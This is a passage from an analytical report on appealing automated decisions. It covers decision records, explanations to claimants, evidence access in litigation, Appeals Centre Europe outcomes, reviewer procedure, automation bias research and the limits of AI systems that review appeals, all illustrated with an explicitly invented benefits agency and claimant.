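The decision record belongs to the step that Cobbe and colleagues call "use". They insist that records of this step must show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the written procedure. For example, after HMRC made an unplanned change to its search period, the pilot's documents would have misled anyone reviewing a suspension.

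A complete file on Jessica Paine could have shown a reviewer which travel data HMRC used, but not why HMRC sent the letter before looking for other evidence of residence. The reviewer would also have needed the record of HMRC's decision to postpone the payroll check.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use it. They warn that an investigator can miss important facts in an enormous file. They do not test their framework on a working system, so each organisation still has to work out which records its reviewers use. They also acknowledge that good records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

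### What the person is told

The agency does not have to send Marsh everything it keeps. Its reviewers may need the model version, the score and a list of staff who opened the file, but Marsh mainly needs to know which facts counted against her, where they came from and how to correct them. The law often requires some explanation, but an organisation can meet the legal minimum and still leave the person unable to respond.

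Suppose the agency's letter to Marsh gives "inconsistent income information" as the reason for blocking her claim. This is true, but Marsh knows of no inconsistency and may think she filled in the form incorrectly. A better letter would say that payroll data shows £2,900 for February, while she declared £1,450. She would probably notice at once that the larger figure is exactly double, and she would know that a payslip could settle the matter.

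The letter should also say whether software made the decision, how to appeal and by what date, and what happens to Marsh's claim in the meantime. It can leave out the model's code and other people's data. If Marsh has an adviser, she should be able to ask for the relevant part of the decision record, because the adviser may recognise a problem she does not.

According to Stewart, people need evidence, not just an explanation, to check whether the organisation used the right facts, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test whether a different fact would have changed the result. A loan applicant who is told that her debts are too high for her income can do none of these until she sees the figures behind that statement.

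The better letter lets Marsh verify her income. It does not let her compare herself with other claimants or test the model, but she doesn't need to. Someone who suspects that the software treats older claimants more harshly would need to do one of these, and even a clear letter about their own case would not let them.

### Enough to start a review and enough to overturn

Claimants should not have to prove a decision was wrong before anyone will review it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish a triggering standard from an overturn standard. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, in which case the organisation should review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to change the result.

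Marsh's statement that her income is half the payroll figure, together with a payslip, should be enough to trigger a review. The second run of the model, which gave a score of 38, is enough to overturn the decision. Marsh could not have rerun the model herself because the agency held the software. An organisation that demands that result from her at the start has confused the evidence needed to trigger a review with the evidence needed to overturn a decision.

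Organisations often try to help people by telling them what would have changed the outcome. A bank might say that it would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and it is popular because a program can generate it easily without revealing how the model works.

Such an explanation can be accurate without meeting either standard. Suppose Marsh's score would have fallen to 68 if she had lived at her address for a year. The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had moved there earlier. This would give her no reason to suspect an error, and she might wait seven months and apply again.

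One decision usually has many true counterfactuals, and the organisation chooses which to disclose. Huang and Grote point out that advice on how to succeed next time concerns things a person can change, such as savings or work experience. An organisation that selects explanations for their practical value is likely to leave out the ones that would expose discrimination, because those concern things a person cannot easily change, such as race or age.

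It would also be difficult to disclose them all. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a candidate who is neither white nor a man. It would still have rejected her if only her race or only her sex had been different, but would have accepted a white man. Checking one characteristic at a time would miss this. Two characteristics with two values each give three changes to test, but ten such characteristics give 1,023.

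*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines the logic more formally. Let *x* be the true facts about a loan applicant, and *p*(*x*) the true probability that someone with those facts will repay. A lender means to approve the loan if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold it has chosen. But the lender doesn't know the true probability and may not know the true facts. It has a model's estimate, *p̂*, and the facts in its records, *x̃*, so it approves the loan if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*.

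If the two tests give different answers, the applicant can challenge the decision on the lender's own terms, but she has to show that the lender got her own case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations of a model can at best show that it is wrong somewhere among similar cases.

A counterfactual explanation may show that a lender would have approved an applicant almost identical to the one it rejected. If both deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the mistake may be the approval. The difference may also be justified, for example if one applicant is 17 and the other is 18.

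Another common method, LIME, estimates how each fact affects the model's output for people similar to the applicant. It might show that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely, which seems absurd. That would suggest that some of the model's probabilities are wrong, but the errors could be too small to change any decision, or could affect only other applicants.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify better evidence for overturning a decision. The simplest is proof that the model was given a wrong fact, as in Marsh's case. If she proves the correct value and the same model gives a different answer with it, the agency can keep its original decision only by doubting the model it relies on.

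A person may also have evidence that the model did not use. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she can produce drafts and a version history showing how she wrote it. Paine's bank statements were also such evidence, because travel data cannot show that somebody was buying groceries in England. Even if the model worked as intended on the data it had, the organisation should change its decision when better evidence arrives. This usually takes a human reviewer, because the software cannot process evidence it was not built to use.

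Finally, equally good models can produce different decisions about the same person. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other reasonable choices would have produced different models with about the same overall accuracy. Suppose an organisation trains ten such models, and seven reject an applicant while three accept her. Either the seven or the three are wrong, so if the ten are representative, a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

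Freiesleben and colleagues count such disagreement among the evidence that can justify a reversal. A seven-to-three split seems a better reason to review the decision than to overturn it, because the seven may well be right. Telling the applicant about the split would still be useful, since a letter that reports only the refusal makes the result look more certain than it was.

The two papers differ on how useful counterfactuals can be, mainly because Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside. Huang and Grote think a candidate has a sufficient basis for a challenge if the model would have accepted him had he been white, even if the rest of the model is accurate. In other cases, they think the candidate needs more than a counterfactual. For example, employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, after personality tests. He would also have had to show that his illness explained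 his results and had little bearing on whether he could do the job.

Both papers, like Stewart, suggest letting people run a limited number of altered cases through the model themselves. Stewart proposes up to 50 tests, which a person could request within 30 days of the decision. An older job applicant, for example, could change only her graduation year and see whether her score rose. Many people will lack the time or confidence for this, and Stewart accepts that they may need professional help. An organisation could meet much of this need by having its reviewers run the tests on request.

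### Access to evidence in litigated cases

Stewart also looked for evidence that access matters in practice. He collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or public bodies challenged algorithmic decisions, in fields including employment, housing, credit, healthcare and public benefits. He recorded whether the challengers got full, partial or no access to evidence about the system, and whether they succeeded.

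Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had some access (93%) and in one of the 11 where they had none (9%). In that one case, California had locked large numbers of people out of their unemployment benefits and reversed course in 2021 after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, not because of evidence.

The quality of the explanation made little difference. Challengers with access to evidence succeeded in 92% to 94% of cases whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no access, and all four lost. These numbers are very small, and the paper's tables differ slightly. One lists 11 completed cases without access, and another lists 13.

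Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the court had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. He could not see how COMPAS weighted the facts about him. In 2016 the state's supreme court acknowledged this problem but upheld the use of the tool.

Litigated cases are not typical of appeals, however. Lawyers tend to refuse cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never reach a court. People with strong cases may more easily persuade a judge to order disclosure, and a company that expects embarrassing documents may settle. Any of these could make access to records correlate with success even if access itself had no effect.

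Stewart's choices in selecting and coding cases also strengthen the measured link between access and success. He included published enforcement actions and settlements above $50,000, which he defined as successes. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and those challengers probably had stronger cases to begin with. He did all the coding himself, but when he coded 50 cases a second time, he reached the same answer on access in 47 of them.

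Stewart says that his results are diagnostic and do not show cause and effect, so the invented agency cannot use them to estimate how many more of its claimants would win if it gave them their records. The results do show that people in these cases rarely won without evidence, even with the resources to bring a formal challenge.

Six challenges to online platforms failed even though the challengers had full access, because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from much of the liability for what their users post. An appeal therefore needs both evidence that a decision was wrong and someone with the power and duty to correct it.

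### Appeals Centre Europe

Evidence is missing on a much larger scale in disputes with social media platforms. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Ireland, reviews platforms' decisions under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Centre can make a default decision in the user's favour.

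Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 were eligible, and the Centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision.

| Result | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user, without the content | 7,378 | 72% |

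The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of the 2,907 cases where it saw the content, or 59%. Including default decisions, users won 9,092 of 10,285 cases, or 88%. The higher rate mostly reflects how often platforms failed to supply the content, so it is weak evidence of how often they were wrong.

The 59% overturn rate is a better guide to the cases the Centre examined, but nobody knows whether the default cases were similar. If the Centre had seen the content in every case, its overturn rate could have been anywhere from 17%, if the platforms were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in all of them.

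Most of the 2,907 cases also concerned posts that a platform had left up but someone else wanted removed. The Centre overturned 63% of those decisions. It overturned 52% of the nearly 600 decisions that users challenged over the removal of their own content. Both rates describe only people who complained to an outside body, not users in general.

Account suspensions were the most common type of dispute. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the Centre obtained the content and reviewed the decision in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those decisions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accounted for over 4,600 of the eligible suspensions but supplied the content in fewer than 100.

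In *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, Jahangir (2025) interviewed Thomas Hughes, chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, about content that platforms had not provided to the Centre. Hughes said that platforms sometimes could not find the content and sometimes refused to share it, for instance because they disputed that the case was eligible. YouTube had blamed inadequate privacy safeguards, which Hughes called misleading because the Centre had agreed terms with other platforms much faster. The Centre has since reached an agreement with YouTube and received its first content from the platform.

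The Centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but in some cases there may be no single post to send. Most of the eligible accounts had been suspended under the platforms' account policies, which may concern a user's conduct over time. A proper decision record would solve this, since it would contain whatever the platform had relied on, whether one post or a pattern of behaviour.

A default decision may change nothing for the user. The Centre's decisions are not binding, and after a default it does not know whether the suspension was wrong, so it cannot give the platform reasons against it. The Centre says frustrated users write to it every week. It also lacks consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions.

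Even when the Centre reviews the content, the platform may not comply with its decision. Three civil society organisations disputed posts that platforms had left online, mostly over hate speech, and the Centre issued more than 1,000 decisions after seeing the content. It overturned the platform's decision in over two-thirds of these cases but knows of only a handful in which the platform complied. Users have a better chance when the Centre makes a specific finding and the platform is willing to act on it. For example, TikTok sent the Centre the post that had led to a Romanian user losing their account, the Centre found that it was not hate speech, and TikTok implemented the decision.

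The default procedure resembles Stewart's proposal to presume in favour of a person whose records are missing. The Centre's experience suggests that such a presumption works only if the decision binds the organisation. If the invented agency had to pay Marsh's claim because it lost her record, it would soon take better care of its records. A platform that can ignore a default decision has much less reason to keep good records.

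### Privacy, fraud and cost

Detailed records can harm people. Marsh's file contains her income, address and bank statement, which a thief or a curious employee could misuse. Cobbe and colleagues also warn that the police or intelligence services may take an interest in such records. An organisation should therefore encrypt them, restrict who can open them and log every access.

The agency should also delete records when they are no longer needed. It has to keep each record at least until the deadline for an appeal has passed, plus the time it takes to decide one, and an appeal should stop the deletion until the case is over. If the agency allowed three months for an appeal, it might keep an undisputed record for four. Stewart suggests three years, which would help people who discover a pattern late or go to court, but would expose everyone's data for longer. One compromise is to delete names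 and documents early and keep the version, threshold, output and main inputs for audits, as long as these cannot easily identify anyone.

Fraud investigators worry that explanations will teach criminals how to avoid detection. The agency can tell Marsh about the two income figures without revealing her score, the threshold or the weight it gives to a recent change of address. The reviewer should see all of this information. If the agency withholds a fact from the claimant, it should record why, so that the reviewer can judge the reason.

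This harms the claimant, who cannot correct a fact she has never seen. For fraud systems, Stewart proposes licensed representatives who could examine the evidence on a person's behalf without passing on the details, and access that opens once the immediate risk is over. He acknowledges that someone would have to create the necessary institutions. Until then, the reviewer should at least give the person the gist of the allegation and ask about it, because an innocent explanation may not be in the file.

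The cost of keeping records depends on what they contain. If a record of figures and text takes up 50 kilobytes, the invented agency's 50,000 decisions a month would fill 2.5 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Videos and scanned documents need far more space, and adapting old software to save its inputs can be expensive.

Poor records also cost money by adding to reviewers' work. If missing information added half an hour to each of the agency's 290 monthly appeals, its reviewers would need another 145 hours a month, and they have only 45 to spare.

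An organisation can save money by keeping less detailed records of less serious decisions. It should grade its records by harm and reversibility, the same criteria it uses to grade its decisions. Stewart would grade access mainly by sector, with full access in fields such as housing, healthcare and employment, and limited access in content moderation. But content moderation can also do serious harm, because someone may depend on a suspended account for their livelihood.

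A platform that hides a comment may need to keep only the comment, the rule and the software version. Before it permanently closes an account that someone earns a living from, it should also keep the earlier warnings, the user's replies, everything the responsible employee saw and that employee's reasons. The invented agency could keep full records of its 4,000 blocked claims and shorter ones of the 46,000 it lets through, and still compare a blocked claimant with similar people it paid.

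## Who reviews the appeal, and how

Leah Marsh's appeal was easy to review because her payslip contradicted a single figure, and the agency had kept that figure. In many appeals the evidence is less clear, and the reviewer's file already contains the original decision. Whether the review corrects a mistake then depends on who does it, what they read first and what they have the power to change.

### From intake to cause code

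At intake, a clerk identifies the decision under appeal, notes any urgent circumstances and assigns a reviewer. The agency must choose whether reviewers come from the unit that made the decision or from a separate one. Reviewers in the same unit know the rules and can correct a payment quickly, but they may hesitate to find fault with colleagues. A separate unit reduces that problem, but the agency has to train more people and transfer every file.

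An organisation too small for a separate unit can still keep reviewers away from cases they have already handled. Reviewers also shouldn't answer to a manager who has a savings target. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers and tells its staff not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

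The reviewer then adds any missing evidence to the file. The agency should accept new evidence, even though it takes time to collect and may be forged, because the purpose of an appeal is to get the claim right. A review limited to the original evidence is quick and shows whether the agency decided correctly on what it knew, but it would have failed Marsh, whose payslip was not in the file. AP says reviewers may need to contact the person, for instance when an address field is empty because the address is confidential, but warns that such questions can be a burden.

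At Amazon, a first reviewer, the Maker, screens appeals from sellers whom the company has restricted, and a second, the Checker, re-examines the appeals that the Maker rejects. Du, Li and Huang (2026) report in *Reviewing the Reviewer* that Checkers often overturn a rejection because they make checks that the Maker left out, such as verifying an invoice, and not because they reason better from the same file. In a set of 27 cases, successful appeals involved 4.9 checks on average and the others 2.0. However, Checkers may make more checks when a case already looks promising, so the extra checks did not necessarily cause the reversals.

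One seller's case began when a customer received food three months past its expiry date. The first decision against the seller rested on two facts. By the end, the file contained 13 facts, drawn from purchase records, a warehouse inspection and the supplier. They suggested an isolated mistake among more than 4,500 transactions. The seller won after three stages and 107 days.

Once the file is complete, the reviewer should form a first judgement without the system's output. People tend to give too much weight to whatever they see first, which psychologists call anchoring, and AP warns that a risk score shown in red can suggest fraud where there is none. Marsh's reviewer would read the claim form, the payroll data and the payslip and write down a provisional answer before seeing the score of 81 or any colleague's opinion. The reviewer would still know that the agency hadn't paid Marsh, because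 otherwise she would not have appealed. Hiding the output also makes the review take longer, because the reviewer has to work through the case from the beginning.

The reviewer then looks at the program's output and compares it with their own answer. If the two differ, the reviewer looks for the fact or rule that explains the difference, which in Marsh's case is the payroll figure. If they agree, the reviewer should still check the inputs, because a person and a program that rely on the same false figure will both be wrong.

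One reviewer can decide most appeals. Adding a second roughly doubles the cost, so the agency should do it only for decisions that could cause serious and irreversible harm. If each reviewer misses 30% of wrong decisions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3).

A second reviewer adds much less after reading the first reviewer's conclusion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy whatever the label. Each reviewer should therefore decide alone, and the agency should name someone to settle disagreements.

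After deciding the appeal, the reviewer writes reasons that answer each of the person's grounds. Standard paragraphs save time but easily miss the point the person raised. The agency should require reasons of similar length whether the reviewer upholds or reverses the original decision, because otherwise the reviewer can save work by upholding it.

Finally, the reviewer chooses a code for the cause of any error. A longer list of codes records more detail, but it is slower to use and makes two reviewers more likely to code the same mistake differently. The hypothetical agency could start with seven codes and a line of free text.

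| Code | When the reviewer uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A fact in the decision record was false | A duplicate payroll return doubled Marsh's income |
| Missing information | The facts were true, but an important one was absent | Travel data did not include a return by ferry |
| Wrong rule | The rule or threshold did not fit the case | A search covered five years instead of one |
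| Model error | The inputs and rule were right, but the output was wrong | The model treated an ordinary house move as a sign of fraud |
| Staff error | An employee misread or mishandled the case | A clerk attached another claimant's letter |
| Changed circumstances | The decision was right at the time | The claimant lost her job after the block |
| No error found | The decision stands | The payslip confirmed the higher income |

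### How often people catch a wrong output

Automation bias can undermine each of these steps. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people generally cannot supervise algorithms as such policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Later experiments have found widely varying rates at which people follow a wrong output.

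*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had simulated the product, so the experiment measured trust in supposed AI advice, not how radiologists work with a real tool.

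Training alone does not seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

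The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so the loss was probably greater in the three that contained errors. The trial was small, but the 95% confidence interval of 8 to 20 points excludes a negligible effect.

A much larger experiment used a task closer to checking a benefits file. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had extracted the figures, but had actually prepared them by hand and included deliberate errors. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or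 category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the reporting rules.

Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but in an appeal system the extra missed errors would leave people wrongly blocked. This is the main evidence for requiring as much effort from reviewers to uphold a decision as to reverse it.

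Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which made no clear difference, but the bonus was only £0.75 and only the top 10% could earn it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. An agency that recruited only sceptics might therefore replace some wrongful refusals with wrongful payments.

These participants were online workers with little at stake, and professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four involved experts doing tasks that fitted their own work, and three other studies of that kind found only weak evidence of bias. But expertise does not always prevent the bias, since the radiologists reading mammograms were experts too.

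Experience may make reviewers complacent when the software is good. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality AI tool. The researchers compared this to falling asleep at the wheel.

People also mistakenly reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public, and both groups did this more often than they followed incorrect advice from an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. The agency therefore can't apply an error rate from radiology to its own reviewers.

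Explanations of the output do not consistently reduce automation bias either, and they sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Access to the payroll return may therefore help an appeal reviewer more than an explanation of why the model flagged it.

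None of these experiments studied appeals, so the evidence for hiding the output at first is indirect. Hiding it for too long could also make reviews worse, because correct advice helps people. The proposed order lets the reviewer use the output after forming an independent view. The agency can test whether this helps by hiding the output at first in some cases and showing it throughout in others.

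### The European checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions, lists controls for human oversight. It covers staff who supervise automated systems in general, but most of its items also suit appeal reviewers.

First, staff need the authority to override the system, and their job description should say so. They should also have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a wider fault. If Marsh's reviewer found the same duplicate payroll return in five other files, the reviewer could then stop further blocks while someone investigated.

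Reviewers need both formal permission to change a decision and instructions for doing it. In an example from AP, a manager immediately sees that software has linked a performance warning to the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system. At the invented agency, reviewers should be able to release a payment themselves or instruct a named colleague to do so.

Under the checklist, staff should also have a maximum workload per shift and should not do other tasks while reviewing. Those who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions should have a break to recover. The EDPS does not suggest a maximum number of cases, which is reasonable because Marsh's payslip takes far less time to check than a disputed medical history.

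Under the four-eyes principle, at least two people independently check any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and a documented procedure settles disagreements. Applied literally, the principle would cover most benefit refusals and double much of the agency's review work. The agency could instead assign two reviewers to its most serious decisions and give a random share of the others a second review, recording how often the two reviewers agree.

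Managers can also use seeded test cases, secretly adding files with known errors to see whether staff notice them. Staff should know that the agency does this, and the files must not affect real claimants. Suppose the agency plants 20 such cases in a month and its four reviewers catch 15. The catch rate is 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. One month's test can reveal a serious failure, but it has too few cases to rank the reviewers.

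The checklist also recommends sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Ten percent of all the agency's decisions would be 5,000 files a month, far more than its four reviewers could check. It could instead check 10% of its 290 appeals, or 29 files, and a smaller random sample of everything else. The sample should include appeals in which reviewers upheld the original decision, because a claimant who loses and gives up will not point out the reviewer's mistake.

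The EDPS asks organisations to display outputs with a confidence score, which expresses how certain the system is. In an appeal, the score may help a reviewer compare their own view with the system's output, but seeing "96% confident" beforehand could discourage them from forming an independent view. The agency should hide both the score and the output until the reviewer has formed a view.

The checklist is guidance for self-assessment. The EDPS says it is not a formal compliance tool and gives no evidence that organisations that follow it make fewer mistakes. The Pakistani trial is a reason for caution, since its physicians had received the kind of training the checklist recommends and still performed worse when the advice was wrong. The agency would learn more by measuring the share of seeded errors its reviewers catch than by counting the checklist items it meets.

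### Software that reviews appeals

An AI system can assist with an appeal by sorting documents, identifying missing evidence or drafting reasons, or it can recommend the result. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of content moderation, describes language models handling easy cases automatically and giving human experts reasons to consider in hard ones. It also suggests using models to check whether the justifications given to users during an appeal are specific.

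Du and colleagues tested a system that recommends outcomes for Amazon sellers' appeals. A large language model identifies why the Maker rejected the appeal. It then retrieves similar past cases, identifies what the Checkers verified in them and looks for matching evidence in the new file. If an essential check is missing, the system requests more information.

A decision counted as a success if it agreed with the human Checker's. A request for more information also counted if the Checker had used internal tools to verify something the file could not establish. The full system scored 95.8%, compared with 70.8% for a language model without the past cases or the option to request information.

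The test set had only 27 cases. The full system's and the plain model's scores correspond to 23 and 17 correct answers out of 24, a gap of about six appeals. Some of the other methods' scores are possible only with a total of 27, so the comparisons may not all use the same cases. Checkers had reinstated the seller in 19 of the 27 cases, so a program that approved every appeal would have agreed with them 70% of the time, about as often as the plain model did.

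Amazon began using the system alongside its reviewers in January 2026. The system's decisions matched the Checker's in 132 of the first 136 cases, or 97.1%, although the paper's abstract gives 96.3%. The system recommended reinstatement 47 times, and the Checker agreed every time. But with only 47 cases, the true rate of mistaken reinstatements could be as high as about 6%.

Du and colleagues attribute the four disagreements to checks that only the human could make. Their results by category imply that three of these were requests for more information about sellers whom the Checker rejected. In the fourth, the system would have rejected a seller whom the Checker reinstated. It would have made little difference to that seller whether the system had reasoned badly or lacked information.

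Agreement with Checkers also doesn't measure accuracy, because Checkers may be wrong. If they saw the recommendation before deciding, automation bias could have increased their agreement with it. A stronger test would compare the recommendation and the Checker's decision with a fresh investigation by someone who had seen neither.

A program that reviews appeals can read a long file in minutes, at any hour, without tiring. With fixed settings, it can also treat near-identical cases alike, which several human reviewers may not do. But it also repeats its mistakes across similar cases, and it may make the same mistakes as the system that made the original decision.

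*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Using a different type of system may not solve this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models for grading work against written criteria, and found that the language models also made nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors.

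Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. They used ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the models' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the models always fail together. By the usual formula, *n* judges with correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to about 3.5.

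Suppose a second system reviews all 4,000 claims blocked at the invented agency and, like the first, is wrong about 15% of them. If its errors were independent of the first system's, it would uphold about 90 of the 600 wrong blocks. With the same correlation of 0.21, it would repeat 33% of the first system's errors (0.15 + 0.21 × 0.85) and uphold about 197.

The agency's actual correlation could be higher, because both systems may read the same false record. Any competent program that compared Marsh's claim with a payroll income of £2,900 would find a discrepancy. A different model would not help her unless it also received the payslip or contacted her employer. In its 2025 analysis, the EDPS gives conflicting income records as an example of a case that a welfare system should hand to a person.

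A sensible compromise is to let software reverse some decisions but not uphold them. It could release a payment after finding a duplicate payroll return, much as HMRC used a payroll check to restore thousands of Child Benefit payments. A person would decide every appeal that the software did not grant. The agency would have to audit the automatic reversals for fraud, but no claimant would lose an appeal because the reviewing software had the same flaw as the software that made the original decision.

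When software only assists the reviewer, its summary can influence them in the same way as the original score. The reviewer should see a neutral list of documents before any recommendation, and should check important facts against those documents.

### When human review makes decisions worse

Defenders of automated decisions object that people may reverse good decisions as well as bad ones, and there is evidence for this. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people given an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people without them, but worse than the algorithm alone.

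A review reduces errors only if it corrects more of them than it introduces. Let *e* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *s* the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. The condition is then *es* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose 200 people appeal, and 30 of the decisions were wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses 10% of the right ones will correct 18 errors and make 17 new ones. If only ten of the 200 decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would correct six and make 19 new errors. When the original decisions are more accurate, a reviewer has to make fewer mistakes for the review to remove more errors than it adds.

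This calculation weights both kinds of error equally, although one often does more harm than the other. A family may lose its home if its claim is wrongly refused, while a mistaken payment costs the agency some money. An agency may reasonably accept several mistaken payments to prevent one such refusal, as long as it decides this openly and does not leave the choice to each reviewer.

Reviewers are most useful when they know something the software does not. In earlier work, including a study of child-welfare screening by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), experts used context to make up for some of an algorithm's faults. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and for some randomly chosen families they could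 consult a risk score from 1 to 20.

When the score was available, hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21%, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The teams did not simply pick the children with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that having the score helped them concentrate on what it left out, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate rests on simulations because they could not let the algorithm decide about real children.

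The trial tested advice given before a decision, not an appeal, and the workers decided in groups. Still, it shows that people can do more than follow or ignore the software's output. An appeal reviewer who can speak to the claimant may have an even greater advantage, since a claimant often knows exactly which fact is wrong.

Research on judges suggests how to tell whether departures from an algorithm's advice reflect information or noise. *Man and machine* describes a study in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Giving a statistical model more information about the cases made it better at predicting those judges' decisions but worse at predicting those of the less successful judges. The better judges were apparently using that information, while the others' departures did not follow it. In another study in the review, race was among the factors that predicted when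 judges departed from the algorithm's sentencing advice.

A reviewer adds information by finding a false input, obtaining evidence the software never had, or applying part of a rule that the software ignored. A reviewer who rereads the same accurate facts and merely forms a different impression usually adds noise. The agency can measure this noise by giving the same completed files to two reviewers who do not know about each other. If they often disagree, the result depends too much on who reviews the file.

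Agreement between reviewers is sometimes the only available measure, because no document can settle whether a job applicant has leadership potential in the way a payslip can settle what Marsh earned. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about discrimination. The law there relies heavily on context, so it can be hard to tell whether software wrongly influenced a reviewer or gave them good reason to agree.

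The agency can reduce noise by requiring reviewers to name the fact or rule behind each result, whether they uphold or reverse the decision. But this requirement could exclude experience that is hard to put into words, which AP regards as part of what a human contributes. If a reviewer senses that something is wrong but can't yet say what, they should ask the claimant or employer for more evidence before deciding.

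## Deadlines, queues and what happens meanwhile

The invented agency could truthfully report that it had decided Leah Marsh's appeal in 11 days, but she was paid 14 days after she appealed and 20 days after the block. An organisation that promises quick appeals has to choose which of these periods to measure. It also needs enough reviewers to keep the promise, and a rule on whether people go without the money while they wait.

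### Writing the service level

US states measure the time an unemployment insurance appeal takes from the day someone files it to the day of the decision, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Time Lapse & Average Age of Appeals*. The filing date is a good place to start, because if the clock started at registration, an office could meet its target by delaying registration. The invented agency should stop the clock when the payment arrives or, if the appeal fails, when it sends its reasons, rather than at the decision.

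Some appeals cannot continue until the claimant sends a document. The agency can pause the deadline while it waits, but it should never do so for delays in its own departments. It should also report the paused days separately, because otherwise a reviewer close to the deadline could gain a week by requesting an unnecessary payslip.

An average can hide long waits. If an agency decides 90 appeals in five days each and ten in 95 days each, its average is 14 days, although one person in ten waited over three months. The 65-day average at Appeals Centre Europe likewise doesn't show how long its slowest cases took. A percentile target is harder to meet. The agency in the example would miss a target of deciding 95% of appeals within 14 days, because it decided only 90% in that time.

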